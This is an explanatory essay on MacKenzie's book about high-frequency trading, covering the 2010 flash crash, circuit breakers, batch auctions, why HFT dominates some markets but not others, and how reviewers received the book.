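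This trading increased volume, and the algorithm responded by selling more. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, for example, the algorithm's target would rise from 900 to 4,500, even if no new investor wanted to buy. Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes the report's statement that high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity".

The fall spread to the share market when traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares against them. Many market makers withdrew their orders, leaving little in some order books except stub quotes, placeholders at prices so extreme that nobody expects to trade at them. Astley mentions that Apple's share price went from $250 to over $100,000.

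HFT firms made the fall worse, but they did not start it and probably could not have stopped it. The 16 HFT accounts active in the E-Mini that day did almost a third of the trading, yet together they rarely held more than 3,000 contracts, or 4 percent of what the large investor was selling. They traded much the same way as on the three days before. The crash developed over several minutes and did not depend on nanosecond speed, so slower algorithms following the same rules could probably have produced something similar.

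### How dangerous is automated trading?

MacKenzie told Heires in 2021 that a trading system with almost no humans in the loop is "inherently dangerous", partly because algorithms have no common sense. On Odd Lots in 2026, he found it interesting how few automated trading firms had suffered ruinous losses, and said their technical culture had worked better than he expected when he began his research. He said this was because founders often have most of their wealth in the firm and stay closely involved in running it, so they quickly notice if a trader tries to get around the risk limits.

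The explanation is plausible for software bugs inside small firms. Knight fits it too, since it was a large listed company whose compliance department had reviewed and approved the controls. But MacKenzie gave no count of firms or failures, and he wrote in his 2014 essay that many accidents never become public. The number of bankruptcies is therefore a poor guide to the number of near misses.

Founders also have less reason to worry about losses that would fall on others. In the 52-second episode, the clearing broker would have had to pay once the firm's own money ran out. In the flash crash, algorithms belonging to different owners together drove the price down, which didn't require any of the firms to fail. No founder supervises the whole market, so MacKenzie's warning still applies to it even if most firms manage their own risks well.

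### Circuit breakers and risk checks

Circuit breakers halt trading after an extreme price move and give people time to decide what to do. MacKenzie thinks regulators are sensible to insist on them. During the flash crash, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the SEC and Finra, the industry's own regulator, began piloting circuit breakers that June and new rules for cancelling trades in September. A permanent system of price bands for individual shares later replaced the circuit-breaker pilot.

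Circuit breakers respond to prices, so they can miss a firm that is losing money without moving prices very far. Knight traded 154 stocks, and the SEC counted 37 in which the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight did over half the trading. A breaker set at 10 percent would probably not have halted trading in most of the 154.

Pre-trade risk checks deal with this problem more directly. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like duplicates. Since the rule covers every broker with direct access to an exchange, firms should not be able to gain speed by dropping the checks altogether. They still have a reason to make the checks as quick as possible, which may mean checking less.

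The rule already applied to Knight when its router failed in 2012. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a desk mistakenly used test data in live trading, but it fixed only that problem. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million, less than 3 percent of what the router failure had cost. Exchanges can also check orders at their own gateways, as London's already did in 2015. If every order goes through the same check, no firm gains by avoiding it.

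### Speed bumps

Some exchanges deliberately delay orders. IEX, a US exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds, according to Aldridge's *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Delaying everyone equally does not change who wins a race, because a trader's cancellation is held up for as long as the order trying to trade before it takes effect. The delay helps only if something can happen in the meantime, and IEX uses the time to update the prices of certain orders itself.

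An exchange could instead delay takers and let makers cancel immediately. If the maker's cancellation arrived 79 microseconds after the first taker's order, a 350-microsecond delay for takers would put it 271 microseconds ahead. Makers could then post good prices at less risk, but they could also back out of trades that an investor had already tried to make. Exchanges in Chicago, New York and London have proposed various speed bumps since 2015. In 2021 Aquilina and colleagues saw no broad agreement among regulators on whether or how to intervene.

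### Batch auctions

In a batch auction, the matching engine collects orders over a short interval and executes them together at a single price. A programmer in Chicago suggested to MacKenzie in 2014 that the SEC could require one every 100 milliseconds. If the price of the future fell early in the interval, the maker would have time to cancel the bid at $29.49. If it didn't, the takers would have to compete by offering to sell at lower prices, and being first would not help them. A lead of 79 microseconds would matter only if the news arrived in the last 79 microseconds before an auction, or about one time in 1,300.

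Batch auctions would also reduce the incentive to remove risk checks, since a check that takes a few microseconds would rarely make a firm miss a trade. But they would not stop a faulty algorithm. At ten auctions a second, Knight's router could have sent orders into 27,000 of them in 45 minutes.

MacKenzie supports a trial on a limited number of shares, so that the SEC could compare them with others before deciding whether to go further. He told Heires that the SEC had run such pilots before and that some HFT firms might welcome the change, because the race costs them so much. In his 2014 essay, he warns that exchanges would have to stop sending out data between auctions, or firms would race in the final millisecond. The programmer thought the plan would never happen, because too many people benefit from the present system.

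Evidence from existing batch auctions is mixed. Aldridge's survey describes research on Taiwan, which replaced frequent batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020. Trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, with little improvement in accuracy for large ones. However, individual investors in smaller companies lost more. But Taiwan's auctions had been several seconds apart. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, an order would wait 50 milliseconds on average, so delayed prices should be a much smaller problem.

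In Europe, several exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority found in 2019 that 99.9 percent of the orders in these auctions took their prices from other markets. The auctions are therefore weak evidence of how well batch auctions would set prices by themselves. A US pilot would have the same weakness if the chosen shares still traded continuously elsewhere, so it would need to cover every exchange where they trade. As of September 2026, Aldridge's examples of batch auctions in practice were European and Taiwanese, and Aldridge's only US example of a response to the speed race was IEX's delay.

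## Is market technology political, as the book argues, and what did reviewers say?

MacKenzie's argument that market technology is political rests largely on a comparison between markets. HFT firms' systems are nearly always faster than those of even the biggest banks. If speed alone determined who traded, HFT firms would have taken over every market with enough trading to interest them. They took over trading in shares and futures, but only part of the trading in US government bonds and almost none in European government bonds.

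Vern McKinley's *Trading, from Open-Outcry to Microwave Wireless*, a review in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, quotes the book's definition of material political economy. The term covers how people order the material world, "the possibility of alternative orderings", the often political process that makes one of them real, and the economic consequences. Under this definition, a group of banks' threat to boycott a trading platform is as political as a regulator's writing of a rule.

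MacKenzie, Hardie and colleagues make the comparison in most detail in *Why hasn't high-frequency trading swept the board?* (2020), which draws on interviews with 321 people. They contrast the anonymous order book with the dealer market, where clients such as investment funds cannot trade with one another. A client asks dealers, mostly large banks, for a price, and the dealers trade among themselves in a separate interdealer market. The table combines their dealer figures, mostly from 2015, with rough estimates of HFT's share from MacKenzie's *Material Signals*.

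| Market | HFT's share of trading | Trading that goes through dealers |
|---|---|---|
| US futures | About half | No figure |
| US shares | About half | 17% |
| European shares | Dominant, no figure | 19% |
| US government bonds | About half in the newest issues, little in others | 65% |
| Foreign exchange | About a tenth (immediate delivery) | 60% |
| UK government bonds | Almost none | 90% |
| German government bonds | Almost none | Over 95% |

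### Chicago futures

Leo Melamed started as a runner in the Chicago pits in 1953 and became chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The book says he "had not always been an enthusiast of electronic trading". Pit traders had good reason to resist it, because their advantages on the floor would be useless on a screen. Height, for example, helped in the pits, and Bloomberg Markets reports that the exchange eventually banned platform shoes for safety reasons. When the exchange's electronic system, Globex, opened in 1992, it ran outside the pits' hours and so did not compete with them directly.

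The rival Chicago Board of Trade's system, Aurora, ran on Apple Macintosh computers and showed each trader as an icon in a simulated pit, whereas Globex showed only prices, bids and buttons. The pit traders' influence probably explains why anyone wanted to simulate a pit, but McKinley attributes Globex's win to a technical limit, since Aurora would have overloaded the communication networks of the time.

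Futures also show that HFT can flourish without much competition between exchanges. Each futures exchange owns its clearing house, which guarantees trades, and can refuse to clear a rival's version of its products. A newcomer therefore had little chance of taking business from Chicago, yet HFT came to dominate there. In shares, competition between trading venues was central to HFT's rise.

### Shares in the US and Europe

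During the crash of October 1987, many Nasdaq dealers ignored small sell orders that reached them electronically. The SEC responded by forcing dealers to honour the prices on their screens. Some traders, who became known as bandits, then profited from dealers who were slow to update their prices. Datek, a brokerage that served the bandits, set up Island so that they could also trade with one another.

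MacKenzie told Odd Lots that Island's matching engine could execute a trade in two milliseconds, while Instinet, the most similar earlier system, might take two seconds. Island also let prices move in steps of 1/256 of a dollar. Nasdaq's dealers used eighths and later sixteenths, so a trader on Island could beat a dealer's bid by less than half a cent. Automated market makers brought more orders to Island, which attracted more trading.

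Several official decisions helped this spread. Congress had pressed in the 1970s for a national clearing system, which let traders buy a share on Island and easily sell it on Nasdaq. In the 1990s the SEC made it easier to launch electronic venues and forced Nasdaq dealers to display those venues' prices when they were better than the dealers' own. Nasdaq lost so much business that it bought two of the new venues and rebuilt itself around a fast order book.

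A slow linking system from the 1970s protected the New York Stock Exchange until 2005, when the SEC stopped requiring other venues to use it. The exchange bought Archipelago, another electronic venue, and made the same change. A former employee of one HFT firm told MacKenzie and colleagues that the firm went from nothing to 200 million shares a day less than two weeks after connecting to the exchange. Nothing in the interviews suggests that the SEC meant to help HFT, which was just emerging in the 1990s.

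Europe provides something close to an experiment. In the early 2000s, a US HFT firm had its exchange memberships ready but found that trading and clearing European shares cost too much. Some countries also had rules that in practice kept orders on the national exchange. MiFID I, an EU directive approved in 2004, ended those rules. Chi-X, a new trading venue, opened in April 2007 after persuading the bank Fortis to set up a cheaper clearing house.

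The HFT firm seems to have come back. Data that Chi-X gave to the economist Albert Menkveld show that the gap between bids and offers on Chi-X halved after an HFT market maker arrived. Chi-X's share of European trading rose from 1 or 2 percent to more than 10, and by 2011 it was the largest trading venue in Europe. Costs and rules probably made much of the difference, because the firm's technology had already worked in the US when it failed in Europe, though computers had also improved since then.

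### US government bonds

Dealers in US government bonds, or Treasuries, used to punish anyone who helped their clients bypass them. In the late 1980s a broker called RMJ began showing clients the prices at which dealers traded with each other. It lost almost all its business with dealers overnight and gave up within a week.

Cantor Fitzgerald, the largest of these brokers, was harder to punish because dealers relied on its screens. In 1999 it let dealers enter orders directly into its electronic order book, eSpeed. The big dealers feared that it would give clients the same access next. They had already set up Tradeweb, where a client asks a few dealers for quotes and both sides know who they are dealing with. In 2000 they launched BrokerTec, an anonymous platform for trading among themselves, to compete with eSpeed.

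BrokerTec gave HFT firms a way into the market. Both platforms wanted more trading, so once one had admitted HFT firms, the other had to follow. By the time dealers realised how fast their new competitors were, it was too late to resist. Eight of the ten firms on a list of BrokerTec's most active in May and June 2015 were HFT firms, and those eight did 86 percent of the ten firms' trading.

HFT firms did not get much further. In 2016 a start-up called Direct Match was ready to open an order book on which clients could trade with each other. It needed access to the Treasuries clearing house, which required members to have a net worth of at least $25 million. A major bank had apparently agreed to clear Direct Match's trades, but it stopped answering calls about a week before the launch. The bank later cited conflicts of interest, and Direct Match never opened. This account comes from one anonymous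 interviewee at an HFT firm, so the bank's motive remains uncertain.

The US government did not intervene. It relies on primary dealers, firms that must bid whenever it auctions new bonds. It could probably sell its debt without them, but officials can't be sure in advance. A former Treasury official told the researchers that the market was special because it "finances the sovereign".

### European government bonds

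The main electronic market between dealers in the eurozone is MTS, which Italy's treasury and central bank founded in 1988. It became privately owned in 1997. In 2006, US HFT firms began asking to join, and MTS's management was interested enough to discuss the idea in the *Financial Times*. Dealers threatened to stop using MTS. An interviewee from a primary dealer said that some "literally went berserk" and that several MTS executives lost their jobs over it. MTS seems to have dropped the idea indefinitely.

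Governments could have changed the rules, but they had little reason to. Primary dealers can lose money on their duties, which they accept partly so that governments will keep considering them for more profitable work. If HFT firms took the profits from trading between dealers, some banks might stop being primary dealers. The same interviewee imagined an Italian official who had to sell €300 billion of bonds each year and would have no use for a fund that offered efficient prices but would not commit to buying any of the debt.

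These dealers probably wanted to keep HFT firms out as much as US dealers did. But MTS had no serious competitor in Europe, so HFT firms could not play two platforms off against each other as they had in the US.

### Foreign exchange

Banks kept much of their influence in foreign exchange. Hanbin Im, who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Investment Management* in 2021, attributes this to the lack of a central clearing house. Without one, each side has to trust the other to pay, which makes anonymous trading difficult and favours large, well-known banks.

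Dealers also remain strong in other markets without a central order book. *Supersize me* (Paterakis, 2026) reports, based on filings, that US funds and insurers gave a growing share of their privately negotiated derivatives business to five US dealers.

### How much can the comparison prove?

MacKenzie and colleagues offer their explanations as hypotheses, because they have few markets to compare and those markets differ in many ways. Politics is clearly not the only factor, and trading volume probably matters too. HFT firms trade the newest Treasuries heavily but older ones very little, even though the same government issues both and the same dealers trade both.

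Trading volume does not explain the German case well, because German government bonds trade in large amounts and are closely tied to futures on Eurex, the kind of link HFT firms look for. The best evidence for MacKenzie's view is that HFT firms asked to join the European interdealer market and the incumbents kept them out.

Comparing the markets gives no general rule for which ones HFT will come to dominate. Regulators promoted competition in shares, dealers' rivalry with a broker opened up Treasuries, and futures exchanges kept their monopolies. In *Material Signals*, MacKenzie writes that he found no common pattern in how politics affected the markets. His argument explains each outcome better than it would have predicted it.

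### The objection that the politics is overstated

McKinley is a visiting scholar at the George Washington University Law School and has written about bank bailouts. He is not convinced that this kind of trading is political and thinks MacKenzie overstates the case. He argues that high-frequency traders are sophisticated investors who do not clearly need the SEC's oversight or protection, and that their techniques do no material harm to the average long-term investor.

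The European experience counters McKinley on who decided how traders could trade, which is a separate question from whether they need protection. The same kind of firm succeeded in shares after an EU directive opened the market, but failed in government bonds, where banks and governments kept that market closed. Im concluded from the book that politics, regulation, clearing and the location of data centres had all contributed to these differences.

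McKinley's claim about harm is better supported. In the London data, races for stale orders cost investors about 50p for every £10,000 traded. Someone with £100,000 in shares who trades a fifth of them each year would lose about £1 a year.

Other research suggests that competition between HFT firms makes trading cheaper. Brogaard and Garriott (2019), in *High-frequency trading competition*, studied Alpha, a new Canadian exchange that 11 HFT firms joined over four years. As they arrived, the gap between bids and offers on Alpha narrowed to match the gap on the Toronto Stock Exchange, and other traders' costs fell. This is good evidence about adding HFT firms to a young exchange, but it doesn't show what would happen if a mature market ended the speed race and kept the competition.

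*Material Signals* describes research by Shkilko and Sokolov on the microwave links from Chicago in 2011 and 2012, when the fastest links belonged to takers. When rain or snow interrupted the links, these firms lost their lead and trading conditions improved for everyone else. This effect had disappeared by the end of 2012, after more firms gained access to fast links. The harm to other traders therefore seems to have come from a few firms being much faster than the rest.

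Some costs of HFT might not appear in the price of a trade. Gbenga Ibikunle, a finance professor at Edinburgh, writes in International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) that studies have found effects on companies' financing costs and investment, though not uniformly. If those effects are large, McKinley's conclusion would be too reassuring, even though he is right about the direct cost. MacKenzie's argument that market technology is political doesn't depend on the size of those effects. He and his co-authors say they take no position on the merits of HFT.

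### Who keeps the profits?

Astley finished the book wondering who had profited most from HFT and how they had used their wealth. He mentions the role of hedge fund money in recent political upheavals in the UK and the US, and thinks following HFT's profits might have revealed more about its effect on society.

The complaint is a fair one about a book on political economy. MacKenzie explains that many of the firms began small, started by successful floor traders, particularly in Chicago, who used their own money, kept ownership and reinvested the profits. He told Odd Lots that a trader at such a firm could buy a faster server with a personal credit card and have it running in ten days or so, while a bank might take six months to do the same. This helps to explain how small firms beat banks, but it doesn't explain what their owners did with the money.

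MacKenzie is more thorough about what the firms have to pay others. Spread Networks charged $176,000 a month for its fastest fibres and required a five-year contract, or more than $10 million in total. The best connection to an exchange's computers could cost around $20,000 a month, and on one exchange it was three microseconds faster than the standard one. Given these charges and the rent for towers and data centres, Astley's observation that HFT is not especially profitable for its size makes sense.

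The exchanges' income from speed also gives them a reason to preserve the race. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2020) models the US share market and finds that competition holds down trading fees, while exchanges earn their profits by selling speed technology. An exchange that adopted a design such as batch auctions would undermine those sales. This economic model supports MacKenzie's approach, since the exchanges are best placed to change the design but profit from the present one.

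High costs also favour large firms. In 2021 MacKenzie told Heires that Virtu and Citadel handled 40 percent of US share trading, and that this concentration was worrying. The figure dates back at least to a *Financial Times* report in January 2019. According to CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts, MacKenzie wrote at the time that it "could be an exaggeration". The figure is too old and uncertain to describe the market in 2026.

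The direction of change is clearer than the exact share. CAIA lists six HFT firms that had been taken over, including Getco and Teza. Teza had ranked third on BrokerTec only four years earlier. The biggest firms have done well, whatever the average firm earns. Ibikunle, citing the *Financial Times*, wrote in November 2026 that HFT firms had become the largest force in financial services.

MacKenzie also worries that the race for speed drives firms to trade privately. In Treasuries, HFT firms have begun sending prices directly to individual dealers, who can trade on them without going through an order book. The HFT firm is then safe from faster rivals and can offer better prices, but it also has to show restraint with its trading partners. One interviewee said that if his firm took advantage of a bank's stale price, the bank would phone to complain, and that some of the firm's algorithms shut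 down automatically if they made too much money. These deals may suit both sides, but they take orders away from public markets, which other investors rely on to see what an asset is worth.

The book also cites research by the economist Thomas Philippon on the unit cost of finance, which is roughly what people pay the industry for each dollar it handles. The cost showed no clear decline between the 1880s and 2012, despite enormous advances in computing and communications. MacKenzie told Odd Lots that later data, to 2015, had not changed the finding. He thinks the industry kept the gains as higher pay. Index funds became cheaper, but investors also moved money into hedge funds and private equity, which charge more. If everyone paid 1 percent a year, and then half the money moved to funds charging 0.1 percent and half to funds charging 1.9 percent, the average would still be 1 percent.

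Philippon's measure covers the whole finance industry, from lending to fund management, so it can't show whether HFT lowered the cost of buying a share. It does suggest that cheaper trading has not made finance as a whole cheaper. MacKenzie is not nostalgic for the trading floors, where he says insiders enriched themselves by keeping the gap between bids and offers too wide. He told Bloomberg Markets that modern finance is in many respects better than what it replaced, but that people still spend too much effort on "outracing, outwitting and influencing others".

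### Other reviews, and the comparison with "Flash Boys"

The reviewers mostly admired the research. MacKenzie's University of Edinburgh project page directs readers to an early review by the economist Diane Coyle. Duterme (2022), reviewing the book in the French journal *Réseaux*, calls it a future classic and the first to explain in such detail how HFT arose and works. He stresses that every firm reads a signal in the same way, so the profit goes to whoever reacts first. Delcey (2023), in a review for *Œconomia*, similarly says that speed is essential because the signals are basic.

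But Im adds that takers can also profit by using better mathematical models or predicting how makers' algorithms will behave, and that they tend to focus more on prediction than on speed. Duterme's and Delcey's description fits the race for stale orders best.

Reviewers disagreed about who would enjoy the book. Im recommends it to newcomers as well as experts. McKinley expects it to appeal to only a small segment of readers interested in finance, and agrees with MacKenzie's warning that one technical section can be skipped. Astley found the frequent cross-references between chapters cumbersome and thought the overall picture became clearer in retrospect. Bloomberg's profile, though friendly, calls the book "304 dense pages".

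Much of that density comes from explaining things that Michael Lewis's *Flash Boys* simplifies. Lewis describes a market rigged for insiders, with the exchange IEX as an alternative. MacKenzie and his co-authors think it is simplistic to see IEX as opposed to HFT, because HFT influences how every share exchange works, including IEX. The book also shows that traders disagree about what is fair. Makers told MacKenzie that they help others to trade and that takers exploit people, while some takers said they help prices reflect new information.

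Aquilina and colleagues open their study of the London market by contrasting Lewis's claim that the stock market is "rigged" with an HFT lobbyist's claim that widespread profiting from stale orders is "a myth". They found that races to trade on stale orders were common, which contradicts the lobbyist, but that the cost to investors was much smaller than "rigged" suggests. MacKenzie's account fits these findings better than Lewis's does.

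The most enthusiastic praise came from Stéphane Tyč, co-founder of the microwave company McKay Brothers, who called MacKenzie's study "monumental" and *Flash Boys* "soft porn". Tyč knows the technology as well as almost anyone, so his approval is good evidence that the book gets the details right. He is less independent on whether it is fair, because MacKenzie interviewed him for the book and his company makes its money renting fast links to HFT firms.
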